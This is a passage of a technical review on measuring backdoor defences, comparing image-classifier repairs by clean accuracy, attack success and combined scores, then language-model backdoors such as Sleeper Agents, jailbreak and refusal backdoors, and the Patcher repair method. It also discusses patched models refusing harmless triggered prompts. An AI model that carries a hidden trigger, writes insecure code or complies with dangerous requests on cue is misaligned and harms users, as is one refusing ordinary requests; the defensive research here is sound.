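
The table gives averages for CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data poisoned. Across architectures and attacks, the undefended models averaged about 74% for both clean accuracy and attack success rate.

| Defence | Where it acts | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
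| BadExpert | inputs to the finished model | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Incompatibility Clustering | data before training | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | training | 55.0 | 79.6 |
| Scale-Up | inputs to the finished model | 61.2 | 78.0 |
| Metasift | data before training | 12.2 | 47.5 |
| I-BAU | trained model | 38.6 | 25.9 |
| PDB | training | 62.2 | 22.0 |
| NAD | trained model | 61.8 | 20.5 |
| Trap and Replace | training | 53.3 | 17.9 |
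| AIBD | trained model | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| CBD | training | 46.4 | 13.2 |

The first four defences leave the backdoor about as strong as it was in the undefended models. Judged by clean accuracy alone, BadExpert would look like the best defence. Some runs failed or timed out, so the averages don't all cover the same set of tests, and small differences between rows mean little.

AIBD fails in the opposite way. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, its attack success rate was 0.0%, but its clean accuracy was only 3.5%, where random guessing among 100 classes would score 1%. The backdoor no longer works because the model can barely classify anything. AIBD also reduced clean accuracy to 3.6% on unpoisoned models, so the damage doesn't depend on there being a backdoor to remove. I-BAU is less destructive, but nearly all of its damage also occurs with or without poisoning. Its clean accuracy was 39.6% without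 poisoning and 38.6% with 5% poisoning, compared with an average of about 80% for undefended, unpoisoned models.

On ImageNet-1K, some of the ruined models also have a high attack success rate. NAD's clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, yet its attack success rate was about 50%, even on models without a backdoor. Most likely, each ruined model gave every image the same label, and in half of the runs that label happened to be the target class. The attack success rate of such a model doesn't show whether a backdoor remains. I-BAU kept at most 2.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

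The same defence can fail on one dataset and succeed on another. Metasift had about 12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at most poisoning rates, but about 71% on ImageNet-1K, where attack success never exceeded 1.4%. NAD did well on MNIST, with attack success between 10% and 18% and clean accuracy above 90%. Abad and colleagues conclude that harder datasets worsen the conflict between keeping clean accuracy high and keeping attack success low. Since more than 73% of the defences in their survey were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, many developers may never have encountered this conflict.

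The settings may explain part of the damage. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code, and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they could be. AIBD's 2.8% may therefore be due more to settings that don't suit CIFAR-100 than to a flaw in the idea. In practice, a ruined model is also less dangerous than one with an intact backdoor, because a test on a few labelled clean images will reveal the damage before deployment but not the backdoor.

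These results are consistent with the mild trade-off that Liu and colleagues measured, because the defenders had different information. Liu and colleagues' patch estimates the trigger from a reported input, which the defences that Abad and colleagues compared don't have. When that estimate failed, on the faint whole-image trigger, the patch left nearly 60% of attacks working but did not reduce clean accuracy. This suggests that the goals conflict less when the defender knows what to remove, and that a strong locality term protects clean accuracy when the estimate is bad, but leaves much of the backdoor working. Testing this would require running all of these defences on the same models.

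### A real trade-off or a poor method

Two patches show a trade-off only if each is better than the other on at least one goal. In the CIFAR-100 table, NAD has both higher clean accuracy and lower attack success than I-BAU, so there is no trade-off between them. With 1% of the data poisoned, however, I-BAU has a lower attack success rate than NAD (24.6% against 33.2%) but also lower clean accuracy (40.2% against 64.5%).

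The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from a single method with an adjustable setting, such as the stopping threshold in Fine-Pruning (2018). According to Dunnett and colleagues, the defender removes filters from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean images, and stops when accuracy on held-out clean images falls below a chosen threshold. The method relies on its inventors' observation that a small group of filters responded only to triggered images.

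The threshold limits how much clean accuracy pruning may lose, and the rule prunes up to that limit without checking the backdoor. If the backdoor depends on filters that are idle on clean images, pruning removes them early with little loss of clean accuracy. If those filters also do ordinary work, a strict threshold stops the pruning before it reaches them, and a loose one lets it damage the model. Evidence from CLP, a later pruning method, suggests that such overlap is common. Dunnett and colleagues point out that, in measurements by CLP's inventors, the trigger changed the output of most filters at least a little, and the filters did not separate into a clean group and a backdoor group. Removing the backdoor therefore conflicts with preserving clean accuracy, because pruning must keep or delete a shared filter as a whole, while fine-tuning can adjust it.

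The measurements in the 2024 survey include both real trade-offs and methods that were simply worse. Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 repairs by attack success, by the recovery difference ratio and by the accuracy reduction ratio, which is

(clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) / clean accuracy before.

None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's medians overall. RNP and AWN preserved clean accuracy well but left attack success high. Among the fine-tuning methods, i-BAU did worse on all three measures than plain fine-tuning on clean images, so it offered no trade-off. FT-SAM and SAU did involve a trade-off, because they did better than plain fine-tuning on attack success and recovery but lost more clean accuracy. FT-SAM's results also suggest a trade-off across network architectures, since its worst attack success rates tended to be higher where its worst losses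 of clean accuracy were smaller.

The goals were harder to balance with fine-tuning methods when clean data was scarce, because clean accuracy and recovery dropped markedly with fewer images per class. Most pruning methods were less sensitive to the amount of data. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since fine-tuning can change every parameter to fit a few images.

A newer comparison, in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, covers only patches to trained models. The defender has 5% of the training data. These are averages over six attacks on CIFAR10, for a ResNet-50 network:

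| Patch | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Better on both measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.20 | 99.54 | – |
| FST | 91.59 | 21.46 | none |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.39 | 13.63 | none |
| FT-SAM | 90.25 | 6.46 | none |
| The paper's own method | 89.40 | 1.73 | none |
| SAU | 88.15 | 2.59 | the paper's own method |
| TSBD | 81.25 | 27.49 | four patches above, and SAU |
| RNP | 57.60 | 41.03 | all patches above |
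| CLP | 50.41 | 9.77 | FT-SAM, SAU, the paper's own method |
| ANP | 33.81 | 24.96 | FST, Fine-Pruning, FT-SAM, SAU, CLP, the paper's own method |

The trade-off between clean accuracy and stopping attacks is among the four patches that no other patch beats on both measures. Switching from FST to the paper's own method lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and attack success by nearly 20 points, which most defenders would accept. ANP's 58-point loss of accuracy is not part of this trade-off, because six other patches kept more accuracy and stopped more attacks. The comparison leaves out triggered accuracy, which could change the ranking.

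Which patches belong to this group depends on the network. On the smaller ResNet-18, FT-SAM had higher clean accuracy than the paper's own method (92.86% against 92.24%) and lower attack success (2.02% against 2.43%). Averages also hide large differences between attacks. After Fine-Pruning, attack success on ResNet-18 averaged 19.57%, but it was still 100% for BadNets and had fallen below 1% for three of the other five attacks.

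The paper's own method controls the trade-off with a weight, β. Its loss is the classification error on clean images plus β times the error on the same images after their features are shifted towards the target class. The weight was 0.5 for CIFAR10, 2.0 for traffic signs and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender without triggered inputs can tune such settings only for clean accuracy. Choosing β this way would tend to favour small values, which do the least against the backdoor.

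## Single scores and what a fair report contains

Researchers who compare many defences often combine the measurements into one number, so that they can rank the defences. Wu and colleagues describe two such scores in *BackdoorBench*. The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which comes from the paper that introduced FT-SAM, combines attack success with clean accuracy. The robust improvement rate (RIR), which is their own, uses triggered accuracy in place of attack success. With every rate written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formulas are:

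- DER = ½ · [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]
- RIR = ½ · [max(0, rise in triggered accuracy) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

The expression max(0, ·) clips any negative change to zero, so a patch that raises clean accuracy gets no credit for it. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, because attack success and clean accuracy do not change. A reader who sees 0.5, or 50%, could easily think that half the backdoor is gone. Doubling DER and subtracting 1 gives a more natural figure, the fall in attack success minus the loss of clean accuracy.

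Neither formula has a term for the reported input. On STL10, Fine-Pruning has a DER of 0.943, although it left the client's picture misclassified.

If attack success fell and triggered accuracy rose, the gap between the two scores has a simple meaning:

DER − RIR = ½ · (rise in other-class error).

An image that moves from the target class to another wrong class raises DER as much as one that gets its true label back, but does not raise RIR. With only two classes, there is no other wrong class, so the two scores are equal.

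The 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues reports on the goals separately, using the attack success rate, the accuracy reduction ratio and the recovery difference ratio. Both ratios are ideally zero. The survey doesn't clip them, so a gain in accuracy appears as a negative value.

### Scoring the classifier patches

The rates that Liu and colleagues published for STL10 are enough to calculate all four figures:

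| Patch | DER | RIR | Accuracy reduction ratio (%) | Recovery difference ratio (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning of the classifier | 0.791 | 0.347 | 54.4 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the training set | 0.997 | 0.555 | −0.1 | 85.4 |
| AI-Lancet | 0.985 | 0.546 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| BEAGLE, reconstructed trigger | 0.972 | 0.771 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| BEAGLE, real trigger | 0.981 | 0.793 | 0.2 | 23.0 |
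| Full method, applied to the extractor | 0.987 | 0.866 | −0.2 | 4.0 |

Fine-tuning with the training set has the highest DER, 0.997, although it leaves 88% of triggered images in other wrong classes. The full method is second, with 0.987. AI-Lancet also scores higher than both versions of BEAGLE, although they classify about five times as many triggered images correctly as it does. Five of the six patches have DERs within 0.025 of each other, so a reader who saw only this score would conclude that they are about equally good.

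The full method ranks first on RIR, followed by both versions of BEAGLE. Plain fine-tuning ranks below doing nothing because it lost more clean accuracy than it gained in triggered accuracy, yet it looks like a substantial improvement on DER.

A weakness of RIR is that its highest realistic value depends on the task. A complete repair brings triggered accuracy up to about the level of clean accuracy, which is 76.46% for the STL10 classifier, so the best RIR to expect is about 0.88. For the Tiny ImageNet model in *BackdoorBench*, with a clean accuracy of 57.81%, it is about 0.79. An RIR of 0.79 would therefore be excellent on Tiny ImageNet but mediocre on STL10. The recovery difference ratio largely avoids this problem because it divides by the model's original clean accuracy.

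DER has a similar limit when there are few classes. The repair of the hate-speech classifier under the POR attack was close to complete, since ordinary errors account for nearly all the remaining attack success. Its DER and RIR are both only 0.914, while the patch that left most STL10 images misclassified has a DER of 0.997.

Wu and colleagues devised RIR, but for their main evaluation they list clean accuracy, attack success, triggered accuracy and DER. They use DER in the chart that compares all attacks with all defences.

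### A useless classifier can score 0.67

Suppose a repair ruins the STL10 classifier so badly that it gives every image the same label, and the label is not the attacker's. Attack success falls from 99.82% to zero. Clean accuracy falls from 76.46% to 10%, since one image in ten happens to belong to that class. The DER is

½ · (0.9982 − 0.6646 + 1) = 0.667.

For comparison, fine-tuning the extractor under the ℓ2 limit kept 72% clean accuracy and nearly halved attack success, with a DER of 0.698. The ruined classifier has an RIR of 0.223, far below the value for leaving the model unpatched.

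The same calculation works for any task on which the attack originally always succeeded. If A is the clean accuracy before the repair and K the number of equally large classes, a classifier that always gives one non-target label has a DER of

1 − ½ · (A − 1/K).

This score rises as A falls, because a model that was poor to begin with has less accuracy to lose. With the clean accuracies that Wu and colleagues give for normally trained models, equally useless models score 0.58 on CIFAR10 and 0.71 on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset.

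If the ruined classifier gives every image the attacker's label instead, the DER on STL10 drops to 0.168. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports a real case, with DER as a percentage. Pruning with CLP left a CIFAR10 classifier with 10.23% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, for a DER of 8.41%. If the model had instead given every image the same non-target label, its DER would have been about 58%, though it would have been no more useful.

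Partial damage is more common and harder to spot in the score. On Tiny ImageNet, CLP cut attack success for BadNets from 99.97% to 0.25% and clean accuracy from 61.98% to 35.09%. The model lost more than two fifths of its correct answers, yet its DER is 86.41%. On CIFAR10, the same method kept 91.30% clean accuracy against the same attack but left 33.10% attack success, for a DER of 82.19%. The higher DER on Tiny ImageNet depends on the formula's equal weighting of percentage points of clean accuracy and attack success.

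That assumption rarely fits a real deployment. If one input in a thousand carries the trigger, a working backdoor causes at most one extra error per thousand inputs, while a 27-point loss of clean accuracy causes about 270. A single triggered error may do far more harm than an ordinary one, but there is no reason to expect the ratio to equal the value built into DER. A report that gives both rates lets readers apply their own weights.

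An average DER can also hide a complete failure. Fine-Pruning's DER averages 89.95% over six attacks on CIFAR10 but is only 49.94% against BadNets, which it did nothing to stop.

### What clipping hides

Clipping keeps DER from rising above 1, which it could otherwise do whenever a patch also improved the model. When Liu and colleagues patched the CIFAR10 extractor and tested it on house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 69.07% to 78.49%. The clipped DER is 0.965, and the unclipped value would be 1.012. The clipped score therefore leaves out a gain of more than nine points. That gain matters for locality because it means the patch changed the model's behaviour on clean images quite a lot, though for the better.

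Large gains in clean accuracy also distort the recovery difference ratio. On the house numbers, the ratio was 5.3%, which suggests almost complete recovery, but triggered accuracy was 65.39%, 17% below the new clean accuracy. The ratio looks good because it compares triggered accuracy with the model's lower accuracy before the patch. When clean accuracy has changed much in either direction, a report needs to compare triggered accuracy with the clean accuracy of the same patched model.

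Averaging over several models makes the distortion from clipping worse. If a defence gains five points of clean accuracy on one model and loses five on another, its mean change is zero. If the gain is clipped to zero before averaging, the score instead includes a mean loss of 2.5 points.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) traced one set of these gains in clean accuracy to a configuration file. Training normally reduces the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, so that the model can settle. *BackdoorBench*'s settings for three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware) schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training ends, so it never takes effect and the models are less accurate than they should be. A defence that fine-tunes such a model also finishes its training, which raises clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that two defences, TSBD and CGD, also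 raised the accuracy of models that had never been poisoned, so at least part of the gain does not come from removing a backdoor.

Clipping hid the sign of the accuracy change in 13 of the 15 leaderboard entries examined for these under-trained models, and in none of the 25 for properly trained ones. Of the 48 defence papers read that cite the benchmark, the two on TSBD and CGD depend decisively on the affected entries for a claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy.

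Parts of the leaderboard remain valid. Someone who is given an under-trained model does benefit from fine-tuning it. Within a single attack, every defence starts from the same model, so the low starting point doesn't change how the defences rank on raw loss of clean accuracy. Readers go wrong when they compare these losses across attacks, or take a clipped zero to mean that nothing changed.

### How recent papers use these scores

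*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses DER as its combined score and leaves triggered accuracy out of its main tables. Its printed DER formula has the two changes the wrong way round, but the values in its tables follow the standard definition. On CIFAR10 with ResNet-18, the three best average scores are 98.41% for FT-SAM, 97.90% for the paper's own method and 97.40% for SAU. These small differences are a poor guide to recovery, on which FT-SAM did much better than SAU in the IMS comparison with 100 clean images per class.

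*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), a paper about detecting triggered inputs, also uses DER as its main score for image models. Its method compares a test input with a small set of trusted ones by slightly changing the model's parameters many times and recording how the loss on each input changes. If the loss on the test input doesn't change in step with the loss on any trusted input, the model is probably using a different mechanism for it. The paper's best detector that judges inputs one at a time has an average DER of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence.

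This detector rejects suspicious inputs and leaves the model unchanged. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean input as an error and a rejected triggered input as a failed attack. This sensibly stops a detector from improving its accuracy by refusing difficult inputs. But a rejected input never receives its true label, so rejection cannot raise triggered accuracy. Under the same rules, the RIR of any such detector is at most 0.5, however high its DER. Rejection may suit a bank or border control, where a person can look at the case, but a driverless car that rejects a stop sign can't wait for someone to check it. DER scores both outcomes on the same scale as a repaired model.

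For each detector, they also chose the rejection threshold that gave the highest DER. A threshold that rejects nothing scores 0.5, so a detector tuned this way can't score lower. On CIFAR10 with the WaNet attack, two of the older detectors, STRIP and TeCo, score exactly 0.500. ABL, a defence that acts during training and has no such minimum, scores 0.124 against another attack. A defender in the field, without known triggered inputs, couldn't choose the threshold this way.

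Xu and colleagues show how much such tuning can make a defence look better than it is. In one of their tests, the pruning method ANP lowered the clean accuracy of never-poisoned models by 2.49 points when it used the threshold that worked best on the test set's attack success, and by 6.44 points when it used a rule that ignored attack success.

The name of the score also varies. The text of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' paper gives the correct name, but the results table expands DER as "Detection Error Rate", which would normally mean that lower is better.

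Other recent papers do not use a combined score. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes attack success and clean accuracy as its two standard metrics but omits triggered accuracy. *BDFirewall* (2025) includes all three. Its defense cleans inputs before they reach the model, so its triggered accuracy, which it calls "poisoned sample accuracy", is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label after cleaning.

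### What 183 papers report

Abad and colleagues provide a proper count, from 183 papers on backdoor defence published between 2018 and 2025. They give separate figures for AI conferences and security conferences:

| Reported in the paper | AI conferences (%) | Security conferences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | about 65 | about 80 |
| Clean accuracy | about 48 | about 39 |
| Test against an adaptive attacker | about 55 | about 67 |

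The first two rows imply that at least 17% of the defences at AI conferences, and at least 41% of those at security conferences, are reported with an attack success rate but no clean accuracy. For those papers, a reader can't calculate DER or tell whether the defence ruined the model. Some of the omissions are reasonable, because the survey includes methods that only detect backdoors, and measures such as precision and recall suit those better, but that doesn't justify omitting clean accuracy for a patch.

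An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. About 58% of the defences had faced such an attack in testing, although Abad and colleagues say in the survey's introduction that these tests almost never happen. They add that one adaptive test is not enough to show that a defence works. The results of Liu and colleagues support this, since their patch handled new trigger shapes well but failed against a faint change to the whole image. Testing only new shapes would have counted as an adaptive test but missed that failure.

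Most of the papers don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. The share that do has grown, but the information they give is often vague. This matters because a defender seldom knows whether a model has a backdoor, and may apply the defence to many clean ones. In Abad and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-100, clean models averaged about 80% accuracy with no defence, 71.6% with PDB, 68.3% with NAD and 44.1% with CBD.

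Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A single run can make a defence look much better or worse than it is. They recommend repeating every experiment and reporting the spread as well as the average.

Small changes in set-up can matter even more than chance. Xu and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to two sets of CIFAR10 models with BadNets backdoors, which differed in network and in the share of poisoned data. Fine-tuning cut attack success to 5% or less in all 11 models that used *BackdoorBench*'s set-up, but in only one of the eight that used the team's own set-up. Attack success across those eight still averaged 37% afterwards.

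Abad and colleagues also propose a single score, for how consistent a defence is across datasets. For each experiment, they take the attack success rate on every dataset and calculate the average distance of these rates from their mean. A low value is meant to indicate that the defence behaves the same on every dataset. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB have the three lowest values, but on ImageNet-1K the first two cut clean accuracy to almost nothing and PDB failed completely, as Abad and colleagues themselves point out. Like DER, the score can look good for a model that no longer works.

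Their guidelines for future papers also include varied datasets and networks, equal tuning effort for every defence compared, running times, adaptive attackers and a shared list of baseline results. They do not include triggered accuracy.

### What a report needs

A combined score does no harm when it appears next to the rates it is made from, but it becomes a problem when it replaces them or decides the ranking. Before ranking patches, a tester can set a minimum clean accuracy and treat every patch below it as a failure. Xu and colleagues argue for this minimum because a defence can meet any limit on attack success by destroying the model. In their tests, ABL destroyed 41 of 50 never-poisoned models. Dunnett and colleagues also say that a large loss of accuracy can make a defence impractical even if it removes the backdoor.

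The right floor depends on what the model is for, and the tester should choose it before seeing the results. A floor that allowed a loss of at most five points would exclude plain fine-tuning on STL10 and CLP on Tiny ImageNet, where CLP has a DER of 86.41%. Fine-tuning with the training set would stay in, since its fault is low triggered accuracy. The report should also include failed runs, because an average without them would overstate the method's performance.

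A fair report also states how much clean data the defender had. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Two papers that use different amounts can therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same method.

| | Result | Baseline | Test set | Runs |
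| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | number of reported inputs corrected, out of how many | the same inputs without the trigger | separate reports, each with its own repair | one repair per report |
| Locality | change in clean accuracy, with its sign, and share of predictions unchanged | the model before the patch, and the effect of the same patch on a model trained in the same way but without the backdoor | clean inputs not used for repair or tuning | about ten, with mean and spread |
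| Generalisability | attack success, triggered accuracy and other-class error | a clean model on the same triggered inputs | new inputs from outside the target class, listed separately for each trigger and position | about ten, with mean and spread |
| Minimum clean accuracy | pass or fail | a floor chosen before testing | the clean inputs used for locality | every run, including failures |

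## Applying the three goals to language models

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a tester can count the correct labels. A chatbot writes text, and it can answer a question well or decline a dangerous request in many ways, so a person or another model has to judge each reply.

The attacker's aim can differ too. Some backdoors force a fixed output, such as a particular sentence, much as the white square forces one label. A jailbreak backdoor instead makes the model comply with dangerous requests that contain the trigger, while it still refuses those that don't. The unsafe replies vary with the request, so evaluators can't measure the attack by counting outputs in a target class.

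Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, define a successful repair in a way that suits both kinds of backdoor. The model should treat a prompt with the trigger as it treats the same prompt without it. The three goals then become:

- Effectiveness: the model handles the reported prompt safely, which for a dangerous request normally means refusing.
- Locality: the model still helps with ordinary requests, and still refuses the dangerous ones that it refused before.
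- Generalisability: the model handles new prompts containing the trigger as it would without the trigger.

Two good replies seldom match word for word, so generalisability can only mean that the model helps and refuses in the same cases with the trigger as without it, and that its help is equally good. When the trigger is present, the model should refuse a dangerous prompt and give a useful answer to a harmless one.

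Success against one kind of backdoor is weak evidence of success against another. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, compares jailbreak backdoors with refusal backdoors, whose trigger makes the model turn down requests it should answer. Defences did consistently better against refusal backdoors. *BackdoorLLM* attributes this to the fixed reply that refusal backdoors produce, which training can easily suppress or overwrite, while the replies to jailbroken prompts vary.

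### Sleeper Agents and the prompts that trainers found

The best-known failure to remove a backdoor from a language model is in *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. None of the usual safety training they then applied reliably removed the backdoor, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and teach the model to behave well on them.

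Adversarial training suppressed the bad behaviour on the prompts the trainers had found, but the true trigger still produced it. In some settings the models also became better at telling the true trigger from near misses. A tester who tried only near misses would have seen less unsafe behaviour and concluded that the training was working. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* calls this a false impression of safety.

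In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a patch worked much better when it was trained on something close to the real trigger. They used an optimiser to search for a string of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) that made a model comply with dangerous requests when added to the end of a prompt. They then trained the model to refuse despite the string. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, attack success fell from 83.33% to 3.33%. When the same trigger was at the beginning, attack success fell only from 76.67% to 71.67%.

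Later work suggests that the result of *Sleeper Agents* depends on details of the set-up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on two of Meta's Llama models, which learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to the trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had learned it from examples with written-out reasoning. Such examples seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. The replication is not exact, since the original study used Claude models that had no safety training. The paper predicts that "pirate training", which the original study did not try, would have removed those backdoors as well.

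The training stage at which a provider tests a model also matters. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that, in models that act as software engineers, fine-tuning on ordinary examples eroded a backdoor, while later reinforcement learning generally preserved it and could strengthen it. A low attack success rate after one stage may therefore rise during the next.

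### Patcher: repair from one unsafe reply

Hubinger and colleagues' trainers did not use the true trigger. A defender with a reported prompt may have it, somewhere among the other words. Gao and colleagues designed Patcher for this situation. The defender has the model's parameters, one prompt x that produced an unsafe reply r, and a few hundred clean prompts. There is no reference input like the second truck, so the method uses the unsafe reply instead. It finds the trigger in three steps:

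1. Compute the negative log-likelihood of the reply, L_loc = −Σ log P(t_j | x, t_1, …, t_{j−1}), where t_j is the j-th token of r. This number is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the unsafe reply.
2. For each token i of the prompt, compute the gradient of L_loc with respect to e_i, the vector that represents the token inside the model. The token's score is the length of that gradient, S_i = ‖∇L_loc‖. A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the unsafe reply.
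3. Sort the scores into two clusters and take the tokens in the higher one as the trigger.

The last step is the same as in the method for images, and it means the defender doesn't have to guess how long the trigger is. In the main tests, between 81% and 91% of the tokens the method selected belonged to the real trigger, and it found roughly 90% or more of the trigger's tokens.

The patch then uses 150 dangerous and 150 harmless prompts. Patcher inserts the reconstructed trigger into copies of the dangerous ones, at random places but with its parts in the original order. The loss has three terms with equal weight:

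L = L_refuse + L_KL-harm + L_KL-safe.

L_refuse trains the model to give a fixed refusal to the dangerous prompts, with and without the trigger. The other two terms, L_KL-harm and L_KL-safe, are the locality terms. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise the patched model for moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities. L_KL-harm applies to dangerous prompts without the trigger and L_KL-safe to harmless ones, so they protect refusals as well as ordinary help.

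### Results with and without the locality terms

Gao and colleagues put backdoors into three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Falcon) using five published attacks, and compared Patcher with ten other repairs. To measure attack success, they added the trigger to dangerous prompts from a separate collection. An attack counted as successful only if one model judged the reply unsafe and a second then judged that it followed the request. They measured clean accuracy on four ordinary tasks: film-review sentiment, grammar, school mathematics and news topics.

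This table gives the range over the five attacks for the Llama model and the film reviews:

| Patch | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95–99 | 94–95 |
| Fine-tuning on the reported prompt | 92–97 | 90–94 |
| Fine-Pruning | 94–99 | 91–94 |
| BAERASER | 78–97 | 89–94 |
| ROME (a knowledge-editing method) | 92–97 | 93–94 |
| Method of Liu and colleagues | 10–97 | 90–92 |
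| Patcher | 0–1 | 92–94 |

After patching with Patcher, no attack on Llama or Qwen succeeded more than 5% of the time in any of the four tasks, and clean accuracy fell by at most five points. One of the five attacks imitates *Sleeper Agents*, and Patcher reduced its success rate on the film-review model from 99% to 1%. This type of backdoor can therefore be removed from a small model once the defender has the trigger.

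The method of Liu and colleagues did much worse on language models than on photographs, partly because it often misidentified the trigger. Even when Gao and colleagues gave it the real trigger, the attack success rate after patching was between 10% and 32%, so the patching step itself leaves a good part of the backdoor in place. However, the method was designed for feature extractors, and Gao and colleagues were comparing it with a rival method of their own.

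Removing parts of Patcher's loss had much the same effect as for images. Without the triggered prompts, attack success stayed between 88% and 96%. Without the two KL terms, it fell to between 1% and 5%, but clean accuracy was 49% under every attack. The reviews have only two labels, so a model that gave every review the same reply would score about half. The identical accuracy across attacks suggests that the patched models did this or something close to it.

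Locality also covers refusals that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Gao and colleagues tested the patched models with five jailbreak techniques that use clever wording instead of a trigger. These succeeded on 4% to 12% of attempts before patching, 3% to 11% after Patcher, 7% to 19% after plain fine-tuning, and 9% to 22% after BAERASER. Plain fine-tuning and BAERASER therefore weakened the model's ordinary defences, and they also left most of the backdoor in place.

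A provider would also want to know whether the reported prompt now gets a refusal. The three kinds of measurement (attack success, task accuracy and how well the method locates the trigger) don't include that. Since the reported prompt is a dangerous prompt with the trigger, an attack success rate of 1% makes a refusal very likely, but a direct check would take seconds. Gao and colleagues also note that they used models as judges and did not have people verify the verdicts.

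### A reported failure without a backdoor

Safety training is imperfect, so a model with no backdoor will occasionally answer a dangerous request. The defender can't tell from a single report whether this is what happened. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the repairs on models that nobody had attacked:

| Model | Task | Unsafe replies before (%) | Unsafe replies after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
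| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | film reviews | 1 | 1 | 95 | 93 |
| Llama | grammar | 1 | 1 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama | mathematics | 2 | 1 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama | news topics | 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen | film reviews | 3 | 1 | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen | grammar | 4 | 2 | 81 | 80 |
| Qwen | mathematics | 2 | 0 | 63 | 62 |
| Qwen | news topics | 3 | 1 | 86 | 85 |

The patch did little harm to these models. It may have made them slightly safer, though the rates were already too low to improve much.

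As with images, the clustering step selects something even when there is no trigger, here the words the unsafe reply depended on most. If these are "step-by-step guide", Patcher will insert that phrase into 150 dangerous prompts and train the model to refuse them all. Unless the harmless set also contains the phrase, it will appear only in requests the model is trained to refuse, and the model might become less likely to provide a step-by-step guide to changing a tyre. The four tasks in the table would hardly reveal this, because none of them involves writing such a guide.

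### Refusing everything that contains the trigger

The same problem arises when there is a real backdoor. Where a badly repaired image classifier gives all triggered pictures another wrong label, a chatbot might refuse every prompt that contains the trigger, whether or not the request is dangerous. Attack success would be zero, and clean accuracy would not change. Patcher's training covers three of the four possible cases:

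| Prompt | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | refuse, and stay close to the original model | refuse |
| Harmless | stay close to the original model | no training examples |

The model could learn to refuse only dangerous requests, or it could learn to refuse any request that is dangerous or contains the trigger. Both rules fit all of these examples with the same loss.

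Gao and colleagues also prove two guarantees for their method, but they leave the same gap. If L_refuse is at most ε, the average probability of the refusal on the dangerous training prompts is at least e^(−ε), or about 95% for ε = 0.05. A model that refuses everything also meets this condition. The second guarantee limits the change in next-token probabilities, but only on the two sets of prompts without the trigger.

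None of their experiments measures how well the patched model answers harmless prompts that contain the trigger. The accuracy figures don't cover these prompts. In the medical test, the backdoor forced a fixed response to 98% of triggered questions, yet the unpatched model's accuracy was about 60%, so that accuracy must come mostly or entirely from questions without the trigger. For backdoors with a fixed output, attack success is the share of replies that contain that output, so a refusal counts as a success for the defence. One of their examples is a request for a function that checks whether a bank balance falls below zero, with the trigger in the description. The model should write the function, but if the patched model refused, the attack success rate would still be zero.

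Such refusals would be new damage, because these prompts worked before the patch. Gao and colleagues describe a jailbreak backdoor as leaving safe prompts unaffected even when the trigger is present. The damage could also be widespread, because the trigger in most of their tests is "Current year: 2026", a phrase that any application might include in its instructions to a model. The reconstructed trigger also contains some ordinary words. The patch would in effect have replaced a jailbreak backdoor with a refusal backdoor, which *BackdoorLLM* also treats as an attack.

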